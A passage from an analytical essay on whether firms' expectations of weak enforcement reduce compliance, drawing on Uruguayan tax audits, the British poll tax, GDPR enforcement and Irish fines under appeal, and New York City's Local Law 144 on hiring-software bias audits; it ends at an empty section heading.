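The Uruguayan survey provides some evidence that firms learn from their own experience. Firms that remembered an audit in the past three years put the chance of a future audit at 63.9%, compared with 38.1% for the rest. But only about 14 of the surveyed firms without audit information had been audited, and the authority may in fact be more likely to pick a firm it has audited before.

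The 38.1% is more informative because it comes from firms that had gone at least three years without an audit and still expected audits at more than three times the real rate. At the real rate, more than half of firms would go 15 years without an audit if audits were random. These firms apparently learned more slowly than Sweden's file-sharers, who may have realised within months that prosecutions were rare.

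This is a problem for the third step, at least for tax. It is also a problem for the claim as a whole, because firms that overestimate their risk can keep complying with a weakly enforced rule. When all 100 firms in the earlier example violated, each faced a 10% risk of a fine. If they had overestimated that risk as much as the Uruguayan firms did, they would have put it at about 35%, well above the 15% at which complying becomes cheaper, and the low-compliance equilibrium would have disappeared. This assumes that firms act on probabilities, which the letters give us reason to doubt. But if fear matters more than probability, the firms in the example have even less reason to notice that they would probably escape a fine.

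Firms' overestimates of the risk of being caught may not protect a new AI rule the way they protect tax rules. Bergolo and colleagues suggest that firms overestimate the chance of an audit because dramatic events are easy to remember and people talk about them. Business owners in Uruguay have heard of tax audits, but hardly any employer has heard of an audit of hiring software, and one who can't think of a single case may underestimate the risk for the same reason. A tax authority also contacts every firm regularly, and the firms in Uruguay knew that it could hurt them, whereas an employer may never have heard from the agency that enforces an AI law.

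The experiment also suggests that a regulator does not need to hide its audit rate. Firms that learned the true rate paid more, even though it was lower than most of them had thought. But the lowest rate in any letter was 2%, and the letters came from an authority that was known to audit. Nobody knows whether firms would also pay more if a letter told them that the authority had never audited anyone.

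### The British poll tax

Unlike the Uruguayan firms, many people in Britain saw their tax system fail. In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced local property taxes in England and Wales with a poll tax, a flat charge that nearly every adult in a council's area had to pay whatever their income. Many people thought it unfair, and protesters campaigned under slogans such as "Don't Register, Don't Pay, Don't Collect". The government went back to taxing property in 1993, mainly because the poll tax had become "uncollectible", according to official papers released in 2017.

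*Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2023) follows 346 councils from 1980 to 2009. It measures evasion as the share of tax owed that a council failed to collect, which includes tax owed by people who couldn't afford to pay as well as by those who refused. Before the poll tax, evasion averaged just under 3% and differed little between councils. Under the poll tax, it rose to between 10% and 15%, with large differences between councils. Evasion was still 6.3% in the first two years after the tax ended.

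To see how long the effect lasted, Besley and colleagues split the councils by whether evasion had risen more or less than the median, after adjusting for incomes, housing, the size of the tax and local politics. The two groups had looked the same throughout the 1980s. After 1993, the councils with more poll-tax evasion still had more evasion of the new tax, and the gap remained statistically significant until 2002. The total loss was between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, and about half of it arose after the poll tax had ended.

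Their explanation is that people care about what others will think of them. In their model, a taxpayer considers the expected punishment, a private sense of duty, and the shame of being known as an evader. An unfair tax weakens the sense of duty. If that were all, evasion would return to normal as soon as the unfair tax was gone. But the shame depends on how many people evaded the year before, because being an evader is less embarrassing in a place where evasion is common. The excess evasion therefore shrinks by a constant proportion each year:

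Evasion after *t* years = normal evasion + initial rise × α*ᵗ*

Here α is the share of the excess that remains from one year to the next. If α were 0.7, a rise of ten percentage points would shrink to seven after one year, five after two, and 0.3 after ten. The model predicts a gradual return, which matches the councils' figures.

Weaker enforcement could produce the same pattern, so Besley and colleagues looked for signs of it. Councils in both groups took to court a similar proportion of the people they had sent reminders. Tax bills also followed similar trends in both groups, so tax rises in councils with heavy losses can't explain their higher evasion. Labour-run councils had more evasion under the poll tax and might have been reluctant to enforce it, but allowing for Labour control didn't change the result. The most persuasive evidence comes from businesses, which paid a separate local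 tax to the same councils. If some councils had been bad at collecting money, their businesses should also have evaded more, but they didn't.

Given these checks, the councils' actual enforcement is unlikely to explain the difference, but a change in what residents believed about enforcement still could. People who had refused to pay in 1991, or whose neighbours had, may have learned that little happened to those who refused. This belief would have been strongest where evasion was highest and would have faded slowly. It would not have affected businesses, because they had never owed the poll tax. It therefore fits the figures about as well as a weakened norm does. Besley and colleagues measured neither shame nor beliefs, and they present their interpretation only as plausible.

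On either reading, a period of mass non-compliance made later compliance worse for about ten years, even though the original cause had gone and a different tax was in place. This supports a version of the third step in which people learn from what others get away with. It gives less support to the idea that low compliance becomes permanent. Evasion started to fall as soon as the government withdrew the hated tax, and there is no sign that councils had to enforce more strictly to reduce it. The rise in evasion also didn't begin with an expectation of weak enforcement. Many people openly refused to pay in protest, unlike the households in Bassetto and Phelan's model of a tax riot, who misreport their income because everyone else does.

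British taxpayers also had a long habit of paying local taxes to return to, whereas employers have no habit of auditing their hiring software. If most employers ignore the duty in its first years, not auditing will be the closest thing to a norm, and waiting for compliance to recover, as it did in Britain, may not work.

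## Data protection in Europe: what eight years of GDPR enforcement show

Employers have had little time to learn how AI laws are enforced, but companies in Europe have watched regulators enforce the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since it took effect on May 25, 2018. If weak enforcement teaches firms to ignore a law, compliance with the GDPR should have improved in 2018 and then slipped.

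The GDPR requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data (such as consent), to explain in plain language how they use it, and to give people a copy of their own data on request. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, many regulators had no power to impose serious fines. They can now impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), a paper on the automated auctions behind online advertising, attributes a dramatic improvement in many sectors to these fines. But it attributes poor compliance in the auction business largely to poor enforcement, and argues that companies in other sectors may conclude that they can break the law with impunity if regulators continue not to act.

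Each member state has its own data protection authority. A company active in several countries answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main European establishment, called the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities have a seat, settles the dispute. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. One slow authority can therefore shape what companies across the EU expect from enforcement.

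### Websites that dropped vendors and took them back

A typical website uses outside vendors to supply advertisements, count visitors or play videos, and many of these vendors receive data about the visitor. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 leading websites around the world. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU, and websites that risked larger penalties dropped more vendors.

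No regulator could have completed a case under the new law within a week, so the websites' operators were responding to the law itself or to what they expected regulators to do. The link with the size of the penalties suggests that expected fines were at least part of the reason they responded. This is better evidence that beliefs affect companies' conduct than the studies of paper mills and nursing homes, although nobody asked the operators what they believed.

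Johnson and colleagues report that the overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Websites had tended to keep the largest vendors, and *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version in a management journal, puts the initial rise in the vendor market's concentration at 17%. That rise had also faded by the end of the year, so smaller vendors presumably won back some of their customers.

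A larger and longer study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed over 110,000 websites for 18 months. It found that they reduced their connections to vendors after the GDPR took effect, especially connections that involved personal data. Websites for audiences outside the EU did the same, although the GDPR did not bind them. Fear of a European fine can't directly explain their conduct. Perhaps they copied European sites, or vendors changed their products for all customers.

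### Why the vendors came back

The rebound is consistent with the decline the claim predicts, but it has at least four possible explanations, and only one clearly involves a fall in compliance.

| Explanation | Why websites dropped vendors | Why they took them back | Did compliance fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading fear | They expected fines | No fines came | Yes |
| Legal learning | They were unsure what the law allowed | Their lawyers concluded that most vendors were lawful | No |
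| Consent tools | They had no proper way to ask for consent | They installed pop-ups that asked for it | Only if the pop-ups broke the law |
| Changes by vendors | Vendors' contracts or products did not meet the new rules | The vendors fixed them | No |

Fading fear and legal learning could each explain why the cuts persisted among advertising vendors. Regulators were watching these vendors, so fear would have kept websites cautious about them. But the vendors also depend heavily on personal data, and their legal position was unusually doubtful, so a lawyer reviewing a website's vendors would probably have approved a video player long before an advertising exchange.

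The timing makes it less likely that fear of enforcement had faded, because the GDPR had applied for only seven months by December 2018. Large cases take years, and Ireland did not impose its first GDPR fine until April 2020. At the end of 2018, a careful firm could therefore tell almost nothing about whether its regulator was hard-working or idle. But Sweden's file-sharers seem to have relaxed within about six months, so some websites may have too.

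Much of the rebound was therefore probably legal learning or new consent tools, though the vendor counts alone can't establish how much. It would help to know whether the returning vendors received personal data before visitors clicked anything, because consent tools wouldn't explain their return if they did. The number of vendors is also a poor measure of compliance, because the GDPR sets no limit on it. Compliance depends on whether a website has a legal ground, such as valid consent, for using its vendors, so a website with 30 vendors can comply when one with three does not.

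### Privacy policies that stayed hard to read

Privacy policies show compliance more directly because the law regulates the text itself. A policy has to contain certain information and present it in clear and plain language. An official can check the information against a list but has to judge whether the language is plain, so a violation of the language requirement is harder to prove.

In *Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability*, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024) used software to measure how much German firms' privacy policies disclosed and how easy they were to read. The policies date from 2014 to 2021, according to an earlier version of the paper (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2023). Firms disclosed significantly more after the GDPR, but their policies did not become more readable. Firms apparently did what an authority could easily verify and neglected readability, which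 is harder to check.

Germany's state authorities enforce the same rules with different budgets, which makes the country a good place to study the effect of a regulator's resources. *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2025) finds that firms under authorities with larger budgets complied better with the readability requirement, but that the budget made no difference to how much firms disclosed. Larger firms in concentrated industries also did better on readability, possibly because they expected more scrutiny.

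In slides on the study, Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that firms won't comply much unless they expect strong enforcement. This is the first step in the claim that expectations of unenforceability are self-fulfilling, but they observed authorities' budgets and the text of privacy policies, not firms' expectations. An authority with more money can also publish better guidance or answer more questions, which would improve policies without making firms more afraid of enforcement. The requirements to disclose information and to keep policies readable also conflict, because a firm that adds several pages of required information can easily make its policy harder to read.

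Firms neglected the readability requirement from the beginning, so the readability result doesn't fit a story of decline. If they neglected it because they thought nobody could prove a violation, they were probably right, and would have been even if other firms had written clearer policies. The effect of budgets suggests that authorities could have changed this by spending more on the problem.

### A few fines carry nearly all the money

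European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to a DLA Piper survey cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that Ireland imposed eight of the ten largest.

The fines for 2025 alone are just as uneven. The figures below come from the EDPB's annual report, as reported in GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. The averages are calculated from the other two columns.

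| Authorities | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €531 million | €133 million |
| France | 84 | €486 million | €5.8 million |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 |
| All | 2,161 | €1.145 billion | €530,000 |

Ireland and France together imposed 4% of the fines, which made up 89% of the total amount. The Irish average is misleading because €530 million of the Irish total came from a single fine against TikTok for sending European users' data to China. The other three Irish fines totalled €773,000. A small firm in Slovakia that reads about record GDPR fines will greatly overestimate the size of the fine it risks. The high totals may therefore deter small firms more than the fines they face would justify, at least until they learn what other local firms have paid.

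The chance of a fine is harder to establish. The best-known figure comes from *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, by noyb, a campaign group in Vienna that files GDPR complaints and wants authorities to impose more fines. The 1.3% differs from the risk that a violator faces, because many complaints don't involve a violation, most violations never lead to a complaint, and one fine can deal with a practice that thousands of people complained about.

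According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 2,569 complaints in 2025, while its four fines came from separate large inquiries. Of the complaints it received, 42% were solely about people's right to a copy of their data, and many had begun as employment disputes or bad customer service. The DPC often settled such cases by reminding the organisation of its duties. The person who complained may then get everything the law promises, but the organisation has learned that it can ignore a first request without penalty and answer when the DPC writes.

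The Irish figures also hint at crowding. New cases, which include requests for advice, rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, while the DPC concluded 11,734, up 12%. Its funding grew by only about €1 million, to €29.12 million. But not every case involves a violation, and the DPC reports that many complainants had used AI tools, which sometimes produced inaccurate or invalid requests. The backlog could therefore have grown even if companies had broken the law less often. Fines don't help clear it because the money goes to the Irish government, not the DPC.

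### Ireland's uncollected billions

The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (September 2026) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies had paid barely €20 million. Irish law makes a fine payable only after a court has confirmed it, so the gap does not necessarily mean that companies are refusing to pay. If nobody appeals, the DPC asks a court to confirm the fine and then gives the organisation 28 days to pay. If the organisation appeals, the DPC cannot collect until the appeal ends. The DPC's *Fines*, a public list, shows the status of every fine as of April 20, 2026.

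| Status | Fines | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4.018 billion |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €127,500 |
| Confirmed but unpaid | 0 | €0 |

The DPC had collected 60% of its fines by number but only 0.5% by value, and no payment was overdue. Headlines such as The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) blur the difference between fines under appeal and overdue fines. But a fine that stays under appeal for years weakens deterrence in some of the same ways as one that a company refuses to pay.

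Eleven of the 12 appeals concern companies in the Meta group, TikTok and LinkedIn. The largest fine the DPC had collected was €17 million from Meta, and the next largest was €750,000 from a bank. Most of the other fines it had collected came from councils, public agencies, charities and smaller companies. An Irish council fined under the GDPR therefore has good reason to think it will have to pay, while a technology company can reasonably expect several years in court first.

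The DPC had collected only €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion in fines it had levied up to the end of October 2024 (The Irish Times, *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines levied*, 2024). Over the next two years it levied more than €1 billion in new fines and collected only a few hundred thousand euros more.

Courts may still uphold the fines under appeal. In June 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, Ireland's High Court upheld TikTok's €530 million fine but told the Data Protection Commission to reconsider its order to stop the company's data transfers to China. Three months earlier, a court in Luxembourg had agreed that Amazon violated the GDPR, but annulled its €746 million fine and sent the case back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the Luxembourg authority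 had not examined whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, and had not considered all the other measures the authority could have taken. In September, the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on how fines relate to an authority's other powers, which may help authorities avoid one of these errors.

### Conduct in 2018, a fine in 2026

Investigations take a long time even before anyone appeals. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million for its use of location data between May 2018 and February 2020. The inquiry had begun in 2020 and took more than six years (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Google went to court in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). A week later, The Irish Times reported that Tinder had also challenged a DPC decision, which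 was a month old (*Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026). WhatsApp's appeal against a fine from August 2021 was still pending in April 2026.

Delay makes a fine cheaper. If Google paid the €403 million fine in 2028 without interest, and could earn 8% a year in the meantime, setting aside €187 million in 2018 would have been enough to cover it. If Google also thought a court might annul the fine, the expected sanction would have been smaller still.

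Legal manoeuvring causes part of the delay. Meta persuaded the High Court to suspend one of its appeals until an EU court had decided a different case, and the DPC had to go to the Court of Appeal to restart it in May 2025. In LinkedIn's appeal, the High Court first has to decide what kind of appeal the law allows. There are also causes besides well-funded lawyers. Maynooth University told the DPC in November 2018 that someone had gained access to staff e-mail accounts, and the DPC fined it €40,000 six years later.

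A slow case can change a company's conduct before it ends. Google told reporters in 2020 that it had recently given users more control over location data, and in 2026 it called the practices behind the fine "historical policies". The DPC still gave Google six months to comply, so it did not think everything was in order. But anyone who judges enforcement only by the final payment will miss changes that a company makes when an inquiry begins.

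Technology companies that expect not to pay a large GDPR fine for many years are right, but their expectation does little to cause the delay. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) knows who they are and has investigated them one by one. Better compliance by thousands of smaller organisations would free some of its staff but would not shorten the appeals. The large companies add to the delay by appealing, but they would have reason to appeal against a nine-figure fine whether or not they thought the DPC was weak.

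### What privacy professionals expect to move their employers

Hardly anyone has measured whether a GDPR fine against one company changes what others do. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 comparable to the research on American paper mills. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) compares a security standard for card payments with the GDPR and an American health-privacy law, and counts penalties per 10,000 organisations. But these regimes differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a fine.

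The available evidence on how companies react to other companies' fines is opinion. In a noyb survey, 67.4% of data-protection professionals thought that a fine against their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% thought that fines against other organisations would influence their company. The small gap resembles the finding that mills reacted almost as strongly to a neighbour's fine as to their own. But the professionals were predicting how their bosses would react, and they have an interest in the answer, because a manager who fears fines will listen to the data-protection officer.

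noyb also asked what an authority would find if it inspected an average company that handles user data. As noyb's *74% of privacy experts see ‘relevant violations’ at most companies* reports, 74% expected "relevant violations". This is the share of respondents who expect violations, not the share of companies that commit them. noyb's honorary chairman, Max Schrems, thinks such figures would be unimaginable in tax law. Uruguay's firms, which by one estimate evaded about a quarter of their VAT, suggest that inspectors might find plenty there too.

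Statista, a data provider, describes the survey of about 1,000 professionals as non-representative. It also reports that 47% of them felt at least some pressure from sales and marketing departments not to enforce the rules fully, so the obstacle may often be money rather than a belief about regulators. noyb also has a stake in the findings. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the group has filed around 800 cases against companies and recruited the 510 participants in a later survey, in July 2025, through its own social media accounts and newsletter. People who follow a privacy campaign probably take a stricter view of the law than their colleagues. On the other hand, a survey of data-protection professionals reaches few companies with no data-protection staff, and those may comply least.

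Evidence about how organisations handle requests for personal data is mixed. Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures* reports that organisations ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the requests noyb reviewed, but a group that brings complaints is likely to see the worst cases. The DPC, which also sees many such cases, finds that most organisations have improved their handling of requests, though it still receives more complaints about the right of access than about any other right. As a regulator, it has its own reasons to report progress. Neither source follows the same organisations over time, so they don't establish whether compliance has fallen since 2018.

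### New deadlines for cross-border cases

In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on the procedure for cross-border GDPR cases. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of Liechtenstein's data protection authority (Datenschutzstelle Fürstentum Liechtenstein), describes it as harmonising additional procedural rules. The regulation applies from April 2027 and does not change the GDPR's duties or maximum fines.

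The main change in the new rules is a time limit on investigations, which should normally take no more than 15 months. The most complex cases can be extended by up to 12 months, and the limit is 12 months in total where the authorities agree on a simpler form of cooperation. Under these limits, even a complex inquiry like the one into Google's location data should have ended in a little over two years. All authorities will also use the same test for whether a complaint is admissible, so a complaint can't fail in one country for lack of a document that another doesn't require. The complainant and the company will both have the right to comment on the preliminary findings.

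Disputes between authorities seem to be a small part of the problem. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the board did not have to issue any binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, while the number of procedures under the lead-authority system rose from 982 to 1,299. Deadlines may do more to speed up the lead authority's own work, but they don't provide staff. An authority short of investigators could meet them by opening fewer inquiries or by investigating less thoroughly, and decisions based on less evidence are easier to challenge on appeal.

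The regulation also lets authorities close a complaint early if the company has ended the violation and the complainant doesn't object. This should free staff for bigger cases, but a company can also wait for a complaint, fix the problem and often avoid a fine, much as a business in Colorado can wait for the attorney general's letter.

The new limits don't apply to appeals in national courts, which were holding up more than 99% of the money on the Irish list. The first investigations to run the full 15 months under the new rules will end in the summer of 2028. Companies would then learn sooner what a regulator thinks of a practice, but a large company could still postpone payment for years by appealing.

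## AI rules with little visible compliance: hiring audits and disclosure of AI-written text

Ireland's Data Protection Commission knows which companies it has fined and is waiting for the courts, but New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) often can't tell which employers the city's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers. Scientific journals that require authors to disclose AI-written text have a similar difficulty. Hardly anyone visibly follows either rule, and sanctions are rare. Firms and users may have ignored the rules because they expected weak enforcement. But the record would look much the same if most of them thought the rule didn't apply to them, had never heard of it, or had something to lose by obeying it.

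### How an employer can leave the law's scope

Local Law 144's audit and notice duties apply only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper, the software does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and a written test 25%. The law applies because the score counts for more than anything else. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 45%, the law no longer applies, though the software and the applicants are the same. That would be lawful avoidance, but an employer could also leave the weights alone and describe its hiring process differently, and nobody outside the company could tell.

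Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't say whether to count violations per system, per applicant or per job posting. An employer could owe at most $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500) for a single violation, but counting per applicant could multiply that many times. Applicants can't sue under the law, and DCWP keeps no central register of audits, so anyone checking for them has to search each employer's website.

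### What 18 published audits reveal

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers may not have used any software that the law covers, so the missing disclosures don't show that 95% of employers broke it. Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the rule or means that the rule does not apply. The term describes what the public knows about employers, each of which is still either complying or not.

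The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which nobody knows. The table assumes that all 18 employers with a published audit had a duty to publish it.

| Share of employers covered | Number covered | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 25% | 98 | 18% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 5% |

Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, which makes the top row look too generous. But many of these tools only schedule interviews or summarise résumés, and the law doesn't cover every tool that ranks applicants. Some of the 18 may also have published audits that the law didn't require, as a precaution. The notices are even weaker evidence, because an employer may send them by e-mail or post, and a student browsing a website wouldn't see those.

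Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. The other two columns are inferences from the law's requirements.

| Employer's situation | Is it a violation? | Could fear of a fine change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no such software | No | No |
| Doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its software | Only if news of a fine reaches it |
| Has decided that its software is exempt | Only if it is wrong | Yes, it might read the definition more cautiously |
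| Is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software | Yes, it might stop using the software meanwhile |
| Has an audit but keeps it private | Yes | Yes, if the fine outweighs the risk of publishing |
| Sends its notices by e-mail or post | No | No |
| Has published the documents where few people will find them | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous | Yes, and moving them costs little |

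Expectations about enforcement could matter in five of the seven situations. The search results don't show how many employers were in each.

### Employers that considered themselves exempt

Interviews give some idea of which explanations were common. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered their own tools exempt. The definition covers only software that learns from data, so it excludes a formula whose weights a manager sets by hand, even if the manager means to discriminate.

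The city had adopted the final definition in April 2023, three months before enforcement began. Employers that decided then that they were exempt can't have been relying on years without fines. They may still have guessed that DCWP would never challenge a reading of the definition that favored them. Companies usually ask their lawyers for a more careful opinion when they expect a regulator to check their reasoning.

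Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. Most employers lease their software, and the vendor holds much of the data that an auditor needs, so even an employer that wanted an audit could struggle to get one.

These accounts are partly secondhand, because auditors were describing what employers thought. Auditors also sell more audits if the law covers more software. Some of the researchers belonged to civil society organisations that had commented on the city's draft rules, so they were not neutral about the definition. But their account agrees with the wording of the rules, which lets employers decide almost entirely for themselves whether their software is covered.

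### Audits that an employer would rather not publish

The published audits report impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

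Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain this, since employers with worse results could decide that the law didn't apply to them or keep the audit private to avoid a discrimination case. Another explanation is that vendors design their software to stay above 0.8. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without seeing unpublished audits.

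If employers withheld audits only because they expected no fine, good results should be missing as often as bad ones. A shortage of bad results suggests that liability mattered too. If publishing a bad audit would add $1 million to an employer's expected legal costs, the employer would lose less by staying silent even if a fine of $547,500 were certain. Its belief about whether DCWP would enforce the law would therefore make no difference. An employer whose expected legal costs would rise by only $10,000 would have reason to publish if it thought a fine likely, so its belief about enforcement could determine whether it published.

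Connecticut legislators have created different incentives. The state's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. An employer that tests its software might therefore help its own defence, whereas a New York employer mainly sees the risk of giving evidence to the other side.

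### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the system was ineffective. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news story written with AI assistance, reports that DCWP had received two complaints about hiring software. Cunningham and Witt write only that there were "very few".

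The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general information line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Yet misdirected calls can't explain the shortage of complaints. If the city had lost three out of four, the two complaints that arrived would mean about eight in total, in a city with millions of workers.

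A more likely explanation is that applicants didn't know they had anything to complain about. An employer that sends no notice removes the most likely source of complaints against itself, even if every other employer complies. But if most employers send no notices, few New Yorkers will learn that the law exists, and applicants who suspect something are less likely to report it. Widespread failure to send notices could therefore make violations harder to detect, even for an agency with plenty of staff.

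DCWP's leadership was reassured by the lack of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach". She also said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under null compliance it would have seen none even if employers were breaking the law.

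### Thirty-two companies, one problem or seventeen

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies, which it found through publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published bias audits, so their use of scoring software was already known. DCWP identified one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the bias auditors' independence, the data used in the audits and the way companies had posted them.

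The 17 violations were potential ones, and one company can have several, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The comparison does show that DCWP could miss problems in documents it reviewed. DLA Piper reports that staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The companies in the sample had also all published an audit, so the review doesn't cover employers that published none, which are the ones a regulator would most want to find.

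Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have looked for those employers. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells services related to these audits, report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement lawful but rarely used. DCWP said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources. If the Comptroller was right, the law was more enforceable than DCWP's record suggested, and the obstacle was partly the department's choice.

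DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had identified. An employer that nobody complained about therefore had little reason to raise its estimate of the risk of enforcement.

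The crowding argument fits this record badly. The agency received two complaints in two years under Local Law 144, so it was not overwhelmed with cases. If half of the violators had started complying, the other half would probably have been just as safe from enforcement. Employers that expected little enforcement in 2023 were therefore mostly right, but the reasons had little to do with what other employers believed. The one exception is that missing notices may have affected the number of complaints.

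### A tougher agency with other priorities

DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission before taking over in 2026. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the City Council in May that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever, with more positions to be added until 2029. According to WilmerHale, the department has a new research division that can support data-based investigations. Levine began the year with what he called a "compliance blitz", in which the department sent notices to various industries about their legal duties.

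Employers that use scoring software may not be a high enforcement priority. The testimony describes cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. A commissioner asking for money picks the most impressive cases, so there may be others. But Local Law 144 is almost entirely a disclosure law, and in *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech on pricing and wages, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" could correct large imbalances of power, and praised bright-line rules such as a minimum wage.

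Other signals point towards enforcement. A caption in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes the commissioner's AI strategy as emphasising existing laws. WilmerHale has advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, along with pricing models and customer-service chatbots. Cunningham and Witt warn employers not to assume that quiet enforcement means their legal risk is low. Both views come from law firms, which usually advise caution.

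Chatbots seem to have attracted more of the department's attention. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that in October the city proposed requiring businesses to disclose when they use automated customer service and to let customers speak to a person. A customer who can't reach a human notices immediately, so a rule like that is much more likely to draw complaints than one about software that an applicant never sees.

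Legislators have also responded to the gap. A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, which would have an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A portal would help only people who know that an employer used software to assess them, so it would work best alongside a way to find employers that send no notices.

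There seems to be no later count of published audits comparable to the one by Wright and colleagues. DCWP's review covered 32 companies, more than the 18 in the students' sample, but they came from lists of companies already known to have published audits, not from a fixed group of employers. Searching the original 391 employers again would take little work and be informative. If DCWP first wrote to a random half of them, and more of that half then published audits, the difference would show how much of the law's low visible compliance is due to employers not knowing about the law or not expecting enforcement. To separate those two causes, some letters would need to explain only the law, while others also announced inspections.

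Nobody has asked a representative group of employers what enforcement risk they expected. For now, the evidence that vague scope reduced compliance is better than the evidence that low expectations of enforcement did, and fear of liability can explain at least some of the missing audits. Low expectations probably made each of the other reasons easier to act on. For example, an employer with a doubtful claim to be exempt takes little risk if nobody examines the claim.

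### Authors who don't mention AI

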